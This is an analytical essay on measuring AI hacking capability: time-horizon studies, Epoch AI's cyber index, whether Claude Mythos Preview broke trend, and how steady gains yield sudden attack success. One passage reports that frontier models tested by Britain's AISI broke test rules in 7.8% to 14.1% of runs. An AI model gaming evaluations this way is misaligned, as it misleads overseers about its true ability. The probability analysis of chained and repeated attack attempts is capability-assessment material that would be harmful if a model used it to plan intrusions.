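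The disagreement is mostly about the oldest models. GPT-2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are 67 months apart in Peters's data, and a horizon that doubles every five months grows more than 10,000-fold in that time. Counting back from Gemini 2.5 Pro's six minutes puts GPT-2's horizon at about a thirtieth of a second, though the shortest task in the study takes half a second. Lyptus's figure for GPT-2 is nearly a thousand times as long. Peters also gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 an automatic zero on every CTF, because they could only continue a text and couldn't use tools. That was probably fair, but it makes his doubling time depend a good deal on two very old models' poor results on very short tasks. The close match between his five months and Lyptus's 5.7 months for the recent period is partly luck.

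Joining the two studies into one series would also be a mistake. Going from six minutes in June 2025 to 3.2 hours in February 2026 would mean five doublings in eight months, or one about every seven weeks. On Lyptus's own trend since 2024, the length would grow only about 2.6-fold in that time. The rest of the 32-fold difference must come mainly from differences between the studies' tasks, human times and limits on each attempt.

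### Whose time counts

Peters's human times explain some of that difference. For Cybench he used the "first blood" time, which is how long the first team in the original competition took to solve the task. When a reader objected that this is the fastest human time, not a typical one, Peters agreed. He had also anchored his estimates for the other CTFs to these times, so he thought they might be a significant reason his horizons were so much shorter than METR's. The best models had a horizon of about an hour on METR's software tasks, ten times what he found for hacking.

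*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) also puts the 50% hacking horizon at about an hour, measured by the working time of a median participant in *Cyber Apocalypse*, an online hacking competition held in March 2025. The competition had a track for AI systems alongside more than 8,000 registered human teams. The best AI agent finished in the top 10%, or in the top 21% of the teams that solved anything. These agents were different from Peters's and were built to compete, so the difference in human times can't explain all of the tenfold gap. Still, a hacking horizon depends on whose working times are used, so reports of one should include that.

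The doubling time is less sensitive to this choice. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, and the slope of the trend doesn't change. Errors that grow with task length do change the slope. If experts overestimate the time for long tasks by a larger factor than for short ones, so that each true doubling in length appears in the data as 1.25 doublings, a true doubling time of six months will look like 4.8 months, and the fitted curve will not show the error.

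Accurate human times matter most for the long tasks, which are also the hardest to get times for because few experts can spare a day to attempt one. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and uses estimates for the rest. It has only a few human timings for the six longest.

### Six long tasks

Those six tasks are also AISI's only evidence on tasks of eight hours or more. Taken alone, Mythos Preview's perfect record on them can't establish an 80% horizon of eight hours. A model that can solve only 80% of all possible tasks of that length would still pass a random set of six with a probability of 0.8^6, or 26%, and one that can solve only 61% would do so one time in twenty. Repeated attempts don't help, because they show only that the model is consistent on these particular six. The results on shorter tasks do add some information, through the fitted curve.

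The tests can't set an upper limit either. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%, testers need some tasks that it fails. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, and AISI says its tasks aren't long enough to show how quickly the newest models' reliability would decline beyond that. AISI estimates its uncertainty by recalculating each horizon 1,000 times from random resamples of the tasks and runs, and the ranges for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have very high upper ends. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the scale of AISI's chart goes up to four days, which is eight times the length of the longest task the models attempted.

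The Last Ones is longer, but it can't fill the gap, because fitting a curve requires many tasks of many lengths. AISI had only two ranges in the spring of 2026, so it left both out of its horizon estimates. The two Astra models' success on Zero Energy, which AISI announced in December 2026, is also a result on one network and can't be converted into a horizon.

Some of the successes may come from models breaking the rules of a test or having seen the answers in training. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five recent models broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of AISI's runs. Peters thought it nearly certain that many of his tasks were in the training data of the models he tested, since people publish solutions to old CTFs. He cites analyses in which this raised scores by up to 14 percentage points on some tests and not at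 all on others. Such exposure could also distort the trend, because newer models have had more chances to see the solutions to old CTFs. Lyptus used several of the same public task sets.

### The token cap

Rule-breaking and leaked solutions make horizons too long. AISI acknowledges that its token cap and simple scaffold have the opposite effect, understating what the models can do. It keeps the cap to compare new models with old ones, and because without it the newest models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated. The cap is low by current standards, as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used about 29 times as many tokens.

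When Lyptus raised its token limit from the standard two million to ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder. That is nearly 1.8 doublings, equivalent to about ten months of progress at 5.7 months per doubling.

But that probably overstates the effect of the tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned online summary of the study, describes the test as a rerun of the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. If so, the model got a second try as well as a larger token budget, while its earlier successes still counted. If, as in the earlier example, a model's odds of success halve with each doubling in task length, and its attempts are independent, then it needs only a 29% chance on each of two attempts to solve a task at least half the time. It has that chance on tasks 2.4 times as long as its 50% horizon, so a second attempt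 alone could account for a large part of a 3.4-fold rise. The real gain would be smaller, since a model that has failed a task once is more likely than average to fail it again. Separating the two effects would require rerunning the failed tasks at the old budget too.

The effect of a cap on the doubling time depends on whether old models would gain as much from a larger budget as new ones. If every model's horizon rose 3.4-fold, the trend line would move up and keep its slope. The Decoder reports that Lyptus's researchers think they are underestimating the rate of progress. AISI's experience supports them, because recent models benefited disproportionately from higher limits on its ranges. Over two years, a 5.7-month doubling time amounts to 4.2 doublings. In the extreme case where the model at the start of that period gained nothing from the larger budget and the one at the end gained the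 full 3.4-fold, there would be six doublings instead, and the doubling time would fall to four months.

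## Whether recent models broke from the trend

AISI considered whether Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break from the trend or part of a faster one. A third possibility is that the trend never changed and both models landed above it by chance. Only results from later models can distinguish between these explanations.

### Jumps, slopes and luck

Suppose a new model performs at the level that the past trend in the best models predicted for seven months later. If that was luck, later models will scatter around the old trend line as before. If it was a one-off jump, later models will stay about seven months ahead of the old trend and improve at the old rate. If progress has sped up, their lead over the old trend will grow over time.

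One model fits all of these stories, and a second one a few weeks later adds little. Say that models typically land two units above or below the line. If *n* models come out at monthly intervals, the slope we fit through them has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of

2 / √((*n*³ − *n*)/12)

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared within about a month of each other. With two models, the uncertainty in the slope is 2.8 units a month, nearly three times the slope we are trying to measure. It takes about ten models to tell a slope of 1.5 from the old slope of 1 with 95% confidence.

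Epoch AI's general Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines tests in many fields into a single score, shows how misleading a trend based on two models can be. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that September, and its o1 scored 142.7 in December. A line through those two scores would have predicted a rise of 23 points a year. The next record, set by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro three and a half months later, was two points higher.

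People also ask whether a model broke the trend when it already looks impressive, which creates a selection problem. If each of twenty models has a 5% chance of appearing significantly above the trend line by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The evidence for a break therefore has to be stronger than it would need to be for a model picked in advance.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

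Using more tests for each model reduces the effect of luck. In June 2026 Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into one score, the Cyber-ECI. The method is similar to the one behind time horizons, but it estimates each test's difficulty from the models' scores instead of from human working times. This puts models on the same scale even if they took different tests.

On this index, the best models since early 2025 follow a straight line until Mythos Preview, which is about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval, 3 to 13 months). A model on the line would have reached Mythos Preview's score in about November 2026. GPT-5.5 is about three months ahead (interval, 1 to 5 months).

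Neither interval includes zero, which is decent evidence that both models were above the line. But the interval for one model's lead doesn't measure how often models land that far from the line. The line also covers little more than a year before Mythos Preview, and the seven-month figure assumes that it would have continued straight.

The index mostly measures exploit writing, and much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from four tests: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-bench, Anthropic's test on smart contracts. Epoch AI had to guess the highest possible score on ExploitGym, but reports that any guess of 50% or more gives similar results. It also left out Mythos Preview's three completions of AISI's Cooling Tower range because AISI had not published the average number of steps. Leaving them out probably understates the lead.

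The SCONE-bench entry may have the opposite effect. Epoch AI describes a test of 405 contracts, but it based Mythos Preview's score of 100% on Anthropic's remark that the model had exploited every vulnerability tested. That remark, in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), is about an updated version of the test with only 12 contracts. If the older models' scores come from the full set, this entry compares results on two different tests. The entry is one of the four that matter most, but one entry in fifteen is unlikely to produce a seven-month lead by itself.

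### Why the first comparisons showed a tie

In early May, GPT-5.5 looked about as good as Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had finished AISI's cyber range The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, one fewer than Mythos Preview, and had done better on various CTFs. The security researcher Bruce Schneier agreed on 13 May in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), writing that AISI had found the two models comparable and that OpenAI's was generally available.

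But AISI had tested the early version of Mythos Preview. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes AISI's results for the April version. That version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also finished Cooling Tower, which no other model had done, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts per model is still very few. If the two models were equally good at The Last Ones and nine of their twenty attempts succeeded, Mythos Preview would get at least six of the nine successes by chance almost one time in five. The result on Cooling Tower and the gap between the models on Epoch AI's index make chance a less likely explanation.

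The early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 on that index, so the difference between the two versions equals roughly three or four months of ordinary progress. AISI said that later versions of the same model can change its estimates of what the best models can do. They can also change where a model falls relative to a trend line, so a claim that a model broke from the trend needs to specify the version.

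Saturated tests also hid part of the gap. Doubling a model's odds of success raises a score of 50% to 67%, but a score of 95% to only 97.4%. On a 40-task benchmark such as Cybench, the first gain is about seven tasks and the second is about one. Mythos Preview had essentially saturated both Cybench and CyberGym, so a somewhat weaker model could score nearly as well on them.

Even if GPT-5.5 had tied with Mythos Preview, that would not have meant that Mythos Preview was on the old trend, because two companies can get ahead of a trend at the same time. AISI's time horizons and Epoch AI's index both suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI did.

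### Later models

If the trend never changed, the best models should have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026, and a typical leading model in September would have been two months short of it. If there was a one-off jump, the best models in September should have been above Mythos Preview by five months of progress at the old rate. If progress had sped up, they should have been further above it.

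Claude Mythos 5 came out two months after Mythos Preview and was modestly better. On CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack scenarios built by Irregular, it succeeded in 36.7% of runs, against 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. That is about the gain to expect if progress jumped with Mythos Preview and then continued at the old rate for two months. The result is weak evidence about the field as a whole, though, because Mythos 5 belongs to the same family and could have inherited whatever put Mythos Preview ahead.

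GPT-6 Astra is a better check because it comes from another company. Epoch AI's June index predates it, so the evidence on whether it broke from the trend has to come from separate tests. Irregular called its results a "sharp increase". Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the FrontierCyber suite, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large gain in about three months, but two models from one company don't establish a trend to compare it with, and the comparison doesn't include Mythos Preview.

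ExploitBench allows a more direct comparison of Astra and Mythos Preview. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports a score of 100% for Astra. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. If the settings were comparable, Astra was well ahead of Mythos Preview in September, when a model following the old trend would still have been behind Mythos Preview.

The 100% may overstate Astra's ability, however, because it scored only 39% on a version of the test rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The new flaws may be harder, or Astra may have learned about the old ones in training. We also can't tell from a perfect score how well Astra would have done on harder tasks. So the old trend line is probably now too low for exploit writing, but we can't tell from these results whether performance jumped once and is still rising at the old rate, or is now rising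 faster.

Anthropic's own data on smart contracts fit a steeper trend better than a sudden jump. Cheng and colleagues add up the simulated money each model could steal. This total doubled every 1.1 months among models before Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, and has doubled every 0.7 months since then. The trend steepened several months before Mythos Preview. I would not rely on this much, because a total from 12 contracts depends heavily on which ones held a lot of money. Mythos Preview exploited all 12, so a better model can raise the total only by taking more from each.

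### The dispute over a "step change"

The public argument about Mythos Preview was mostly over whether it was a "step change", but not everyone used that term to mean a break in the trend.

The document Anthropic released with Mythos Preview, quoted in Zvi's *Claude Mythos #2*, claims a "step-change in vulnerability discovery and exploitation". In May, Cheng and colleagues made the same claim, but only for exploit writing. They argue that the strongest models of February could barely write exploits in simulations with most defences switched off, whereas Mythos Preview writes complete ones for some of the world's most widely used software. They are claiming that a model has done this for the first time, which could be true even if Mythos Preview's performance was exactly on trend.

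Mowshowitz wrote that there should be "zero skepticism" about an overall step change in cyber capabilities. He cited AISI's new results, tests by the security company XBOW, and Mozilla's work on Firefox, where developers fixed more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined. The Firefox figure is evidence that the consequences for defenders have changed, but it can't show a break in the trend unless we also know how much they spent on searching. Mowshowitz accepts that GPT-5.5 could have done much of the same job with an equally good scaffold and similar spending, though he thinks it would have fallen well short.

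His sources also disagree about where the advance lies. XBOW found Mythos Preview extremely powerful at auditing source code, and good but less powerful at validating exploits. Epoch AI concluded nearly the opposite, that the clear advance was in exploits. People who agree there was a step change may therefore have different skills in mind.

Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan disagreed with the phrase. In Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, they call the model "a real but incremental step" in a long line of them. But they also warn against shifting baseline syndrome, which means overlooking a huge long-term change because it arrives in small steps. They argue that models from five years ago could not have found the same flaws as Mythos Preview, even if last year's models could have.

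The two claims here, that the trend did not break and that five years brought a first success, are consistent. Epoch AI's result need not have changed their minds, because a seven-month lead is small compared with five years of progress, though it is large compared with a trend line that covers little more than a year. The argument is weaker against Anthropic's claim about exploits, because Anthropic compares Mythos Preview with models that were two months old. In May, Schneier added in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that the model "isn't unique", citing GPT-5.5 and work by the company Aisle with smaller, cheaper models.

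The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, argued that Mythos Preview was not revolutionary because it was on trend on the ECI, which measures general ability, according to a summary of his essay by ClawdBytes (2026). This doesn't conflict with the Cyber-ECI, because the general index covers many fields and a large gain in one can have little effect on the total. If Mythos Preview was on trend in general ability but seven months ahead of trend at exploits, the break was specific to security work.

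METR's software tests found something similar. METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Mowshowitz describes that as on trend and reads the 80% horizon as modestly above trend. Marcus objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that models would do much worse if testers demanded 95%. That is a fair point about reliability, but applying the same low bar to every model doesn't create a break in the trend.

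The podcast host Rob Wiblin was undecided, putting himself at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* His argument against the claim of overstatement was that the tests with less impressive results weren't designed to measure what had worried people most, the ability to find serious zero-days in important software. He also said no good test of that ability exists. If so, there is no trend line for it that Mythos Preview could have broken or followed.

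### What forecasters expected

Forecasts offer another check, because people who commit to a number in advance can't adjust their idea of normal progress after seeing the results. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It had 421 respondents, and one question asked for the best score any model would achieve on Cybench by the end of 2025.

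Epoch AI's review of the survey reports that the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%, a difference of eight tasks. The result predates Mythos Preview, so cyber scores were already exceeding these forecasts before the supposed break.

Part of the forecasting error came from the survey itself. Its organisers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, without knowing that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 percentage points. Adding that gain to the correct starting score would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

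Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents left and suggested two reasons for the rest. Some respondents argued that the test was hard but did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny, so their forecasts were partly about what companies would publish. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the organization's own staff forecast Cybench scores particularly well relative to other respondents, so the pace of progress surprised some people less than others.

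General caution about AI does not explain why the survey's median forecast for Cybench was too low. The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual), and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). Of the survey's five tests, the median forecast fell furthest below the outcome on Cybench.

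## How steady improvement can produce sudden success

A forecaster who predicts the trend correctly can still be surprised by a first success. A model that gets slightly better at every part of a task may go, within a few releases, from never finishing the task to finishing it often. Machine-learning researchers have argued since 2022 about how sudden such changes are.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

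In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They took the idea from Anderson and Steinhardt but counted only changes that come with scale, which they measured by the amount of computing used in training and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The word has a wider meaning in the science of complex systems, and Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) approach language models from that field's perspective in *Large Language Models and Emergence*.

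Wei and colleagues collected examples of sudden gains in earlier tests. In one test, models had to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero with fewer than 13 billion parameters, as did Google's LaMDA models with fewer than 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

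"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. One of its examples shows the risk of explaining a failure too quickly. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of word meaning, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance on the same test without a major change of architecture, using three times as many parameters and about eight times as much computing.

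The model size at which an ability appears can vary. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 tasks where much larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA had not, perhaps because Google trained it on better data.

Wei and colleagues also anticipated the main objection to their argument, that small, compounding gains could look like emergence if testers give credit only for perfect answers. On six of the tasks, they measured the probability the models gave to the right answer. It rose even among small models whose scores were still near zero or chance. But they thought all-or-nothing scoring was at best part of the explanation, because abilities also emerged on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer.

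Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed the objection into a theory. Suppose an answer consists of *L* tokens and a model gets each one right with probability *q*, independently of the others. Its chance of a perfect answer is *q*^*L*, and the expected number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − *q*). For a five-token answer, raising *q* from 50% to 90% increases the chance of a perfect answer from 3% to 59%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 0.5, in direct proportion to the error rate. If *q* rises smoothly with model size, the chance of a perfect answer can still rise sharply while the number of wrong tokens falls steadily.

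In the first of three tests of the theory, researchers gave two kinds of arithmetic problem to four GPT-3 models of different sizes. When they marked whole answers right or wrong, the ability to solve the longer problems appeared abruptly as model size increased. When they counted the corrections each answer needed, the same answers showed smooth improvement. A test of a hundred questions can't distinguish a success rate of zero from one of 0.1%, so they also generated more questions, and found that even the small models scored above chance.

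Next they examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from which many of the claimed emergent abilities came. Two of its 39 main scoring methods accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had listed. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model's top choice is correct. On tasks where LaMDA's ability had seemed to emerge, the jump disappeared when they instead scored the probabilities behind its choices. Chance alone could also produce some jumps, because about 220 tasks, 40 scoring methods and 10 families of models give nearly 90,000 combinations to check.

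Finally, the researchers created emergent abilities on purpose. Small networks that compress and rebuild pictures get steadily more accurate as they grow. The researchers made the ability to rebuild a picture appear suddenly by counting only the pictures whose error fell below a cut-off.

Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". But the paper's limitations section says only that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and adds that this does not rule out emergent abilities in general.

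One reply is that the smooth curves are real but don't settle the question. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, asks whether an ability that appears suddenly on an all-or-nothing score should still count as emergent if a finer score shows gradual progress. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the answer depends partly on how well each score reflects mastery of the task. If the right answer to a sum is 4,237, a model that answers 9,237 has only one digit wrong but is off by 5,000.

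This reply is strong for hacking, where the all-or-nothing score is often the one that attackers and defenders care about. An exploit that almost works crashes the program and gives the attacker no control. Schaeffer and colleagues allow for this, saying that the best score arguably depends on human preferences, which might themselves have thresholds. But not all hacking is all-or-nothing. An attacker who steals a company's passwords but never reaches its main database has still done damage.

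Another reply is that some thresholds remain even when the score is continuous. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with up to 32 billion parameters on the same body of text and gave them 12 tests. They compared scores with each model's training loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token of its training text. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (two exams and two sets of mathematics problems), scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

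Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous measures, and the threshold was still there. The probability that models gave the right answer began to rise at about the same loss. A second measure, the Brier score, improved earlier, but until the threshold it was no better than the score a model would get by giving each of the four options a probability of 25%.

Once the loss falls below the threshold of 2.2, scores climb gradually rather than jump. But forecasters cannot tell from the scores before that point that a change is coming.

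A minimum model size can also be a real requirement. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that models can solve at a given difficulty only if they have enough layers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports jumps in several continuous measures at the same point in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on what happens inside models, concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all reported cases of emergence.

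### Chains of steps

A model can achieve a first success without any of these thresholds, because the formula for tokens also applies to the steps of an attack. Suppose that an attack has 32 steps, as AISI's range The Last Ones does, and that a model completes each with probability *s*, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing is *s*^32. If it stops at its first failure, the average number of steps it completes is

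*s*(1 − *s*^32)/(1 − *s*)

| Success per step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

When the success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, an increase of only a tenth, the chance of finishing the attack rises more than twentyfold. If testers run the 90% model ten times, there is about a 70% chance that all ten runs fail, so they would probably report that it can't complete the attack. The 98% model would complete it in about five of ten runs. The average number of steps completed rises much more evenly.

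The improvement from 90% to 99% looks bigger as a drop in the failure rate, from one step in ten to one in a hundred. Halving the failure rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing in a row. So if the time a task takes depends on its number of steps, a steadily doubling time horizon corresponds to a steadily halving failure rate. At AISI's 4.7 months per doubling, a failure rate of 10% would fall to 2.5% in a little over nine months, and the chance of finishing 32 steps would rise from 3% to 44%. A model could then complete such a task for the first time without any break in the trend.

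The early version of Claude Mythos Preview roughly fits the formula. It averaged 22 steps on The Last Ones, which implies a 46% chance of finishing, and it finished three of ten runs. This is a weak test, because ten runs are few and the formula's assumptions are false in ways that partly cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is wrong even for tokens.

In practice, steps differ in difficulty. Suppose a model completes 31 of the 32 steps 99.9% of the time and the remaining one 10% of the time. Its average success rate per step is 97%, for which the formula gives a 39% chance of finishing, but the true chance is just under 10%. For any given average, uneven success rates make finishing less likely. Perfecting the easy steps would raise this model's chance of finishing only to 10%, while mastering the hard one would raise it to 97%, so the sudden success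 would come from a gain in one skill.

How long each step takes a human doesn't reliably predict which one will be hardest for a model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) warns that a model that solves a 40-minute hacking task may fail a shorter one.

Agents can also retry a failed step. If a model succeeds at 90% of steps and gets one independent retry after each failure, its success rate per step becomes 99%, because it now has to fail twice. Its chance of finishing all 32 steps rises from 3% to 72%. A retry helps only if the model detects the failure and no defender does. A model that learns to detect its own mistakes could therefore start to finish long attacks without getting better at any step on the first try.

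Finally, failures tend to cluster in the same runs. Suppose a model understands the network correctly in half of its runs and never fails a step, but misunderstands something in the other half and succeeds at only 80% of steps. It averages 90% per step, but finishes about half of its runs, not the 3% it would finish if every step had a 90% chance of success. Raising its success rate then depends mainly on making the misunderstanding rarer, which could produce a gradual rise instead of a sudden one.

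Averages over many tasks also hide sudden changes. If each of 200 tasks goes from failure to success at a different time, the score for the whole set climbs smoothly. Barez and colleagues describe a similar theory of training loss, in which a model learns each of many skills abruptly, but the total loss falls smoothly because some skills come up more often in the training text than others. The score for a whole test suite can therefore rise steadily even if success on the one task a defender is worried about comes suddenly.

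### Many attempts

Repetition can also turn a small improvement into a large one. If a model has probability *p* of succeeding on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time therefore has about a 5% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, 39% in a hundred and 99% in a thousand.

Now suppose that an attacker always makes a thousand attempts, while models improve. A model that succeeds on 0.005% of attempts gives the attacker a 5% chance of at least one success, one with a 0.05% rate gives 39%, and one with a 0.5% rate gives 99%. Testers who run each model ten times will usually see no successes from any of the three, and so report a score of zero for all of them.

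The effects of chaining steps and repeating attempts can combine. In a 32-step attack with independent steps, a model that completes 75% of steps finishes about one run in 10,000, so a thousand runs give it a 10% chance of finishing at least once. At 80% per step the chance is 55%, and at 85% it is over 99%. An attacker with a thousand attempts would therefore see the sudden change while the model still fails at least one step in seven, well before the completion rates in the table start to look alarming.

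The calculation assumes that the attacker can easily recognise a success. A working exploit is easy to confirm because it either gives control of a test machine or doesn't, so exploit tests can use a secret string as proof. Reports of possible flaws are harder to check. A thousand attempts at 0.5% produce about five real successes and 995 failures. If an expert needs an hour to check each result, finding those five takes about a thousand hours. An automatic check that wrongly accepts 5% of the failures would pass about 50 of them, so only about one in eleven accepted results would be real. Finding a reliable check may therefore help the attacker more than improving the model.

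Repeated attempts also affect whether older models could have matched a new model's result with a large enough budget. An older model that succeeds once or twice in a thousand attempts could have produced the same result, but only for someone who could easily tell which attempts had succeeded.

### Warning signs before a first success

If gradual progress leads to a sudden success, testers should be able to predict that success, provided they measure the right thing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple version of this idea, in which a hidden score rises in proportion to the logarithm of the model's scale, and the model starts to pass a test when the score crosses a threshold. Someone who knows the slope and the threshold can calculate the scale at which that will happen.

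However, a small error in estimating the threshold can cause a large error in the forecast. If the hidden score rises by one point each time computing doubles, a forecaster who puts the threshold two points too high will predict that the ability needs four times as much computing as it does. Before the first success, testers have little evidence about where the threshold is.

Partial credit is the most direct way to see progress towards a successful hack. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) describes DeepRed, a test in which each capture-the-flag challenge is divided into checkpoints based on a published human solution. An agent earns a point for each checkpoint it passes, such as recovering a password, even if it never gets the flag. Agents often make measurable progress without finishing, which pass-or-fail scoring would miss.

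In the table above, a score of this kind would give early warning. As success per step rises from 80% to 90%, the average number of steps completed more than doubles, while the chance of finishing stays below 4%. But if only the last step is hard, models could pass every other checkpoint for years without getting closer to finishing. Each DeepRed challenge also has a single solution path, whereas a real network may have several routes in, which makes it less clear what counts as halfway.

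Testers can also run a model many times to detect rare successes. If its success rate grows from 0.1% to 0.5%, a thousand runs would show, on average, one success before the rise and five after it, while ten runs would almost certainly miss the change. Schaeffer and colleagues made the same point by generating extra arithmetic questions. The method is expensive for long attacks, and it needs a cheap way to recognise success.

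Related methods can predict how a single model will behave as people use it more. Barez and colleagues describe 2025 work by Jones and others on rare harmful behaviours, such as helping with dangerous chemistry. The researchers measured how likely each request in a small sample was to trigger the behaviour, then used the highest probabilities to estimate the risk across up to a thousand times as many requests. This helps a company decide whether to release a model it already has, but it can't predict how the next model will behave.

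*Training loss* falls predictably as models grow, so a developer could calculate when its next model will pass the 2.2 threshold that Du and colleagues found. But this may not help it predict a new ability, because they found the threshold only by training models on both sides of it, and a new ability may have a different one. They also warn that losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text. Further training after this first stage can also raise scores on unfamiliar tasks, and the loss doesn't reflect that. This matters for security work, where a model such as GPT-6 Cyber gets some of its ability from specialised later training.

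Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied about 100 public models instead of training new ones. They found that a few underlying abilities account for most of the differences between models on standard tests. Several abilities thought to emerge suddenly in fact rose along a smooth S-shaped curve as these underlying abilities improved, and the researchers could predict the curve from weaker models. They also predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out tasks with tools, as an agent, from tests that involved no such tasks.

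The last result suggests that simpler tests might predict how well models perform on long attacks. But weak models lie on the flat early part of an S-curve, where a curve that will rise next year can look almost the same as one that will rise in three years, because both are close to zero today. Predictions would also be unreliable if a bottleneck like the hard step above required a skill that none of the simpler tests measures.

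Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, produced an early signal of emergence by giving weaker models extra training on the task itself. This *fine-tuning* makes an ability appear in models that would otherwise be too weak to show it, and training on more examples makes it appear in even weaker models. The researchers measured how the point of emergence shifts with the number of training examples, and used this to estimate how capable a model must be to show the ability when it sees only a few examples in its instructions. One of their tasks was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which Du and colleagues had also seen a threshold.

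According to Barez and colleagues, this method can predict whether an ability will appear in models trained with up to four times more computing. That is useful, but the range is short. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3 models needed about 13 times as much computing to add four- and five-digit numbers as to add three-digit ones. Using the method to predict when models will be able to hack without special training would also mean training some models to attack systems, so a developer would have to guard those models carefully.

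Chance in training limits all such forecasts. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models that differed only in their random seed, which determines details such as a model's starting values. On some tasks, some models clearly acquired the ability and the rest did not. As models get larger, the share that acquire it can rise smoothly, while anyone who trains only one model of each size sees a sudden jump.

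For example, suppose that 20% of small models and 60% of large ones acquire an ability. If a company trains one of each, there is a 48% chance that the small one will fail and the large one will succeed, which looks like emergence. There is also an 8% chance of the reverse. Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern with continuous scores, so all-or-nothing scoring alone doesn't explain it. Their evidence comes from fairly simple tasks, such as handling inputs longer than those in training, and may not carry over to the largest models. If it does, whether a particular model acquires an ability depends partly on chance.

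*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) suggests that an ability can appear suddenly because the model has learned a particular attention pattern, which determines which earlier words it draws on. In simple language tasks, such as copying text, each ability appeared abruptly when the model learned the relevant pattern, at a different point in training for each random start. When the researchers transplanted the pattern into a copy of the model from earlier in training, the ability appeared early. Larger models learned the patterns sooner and more often.

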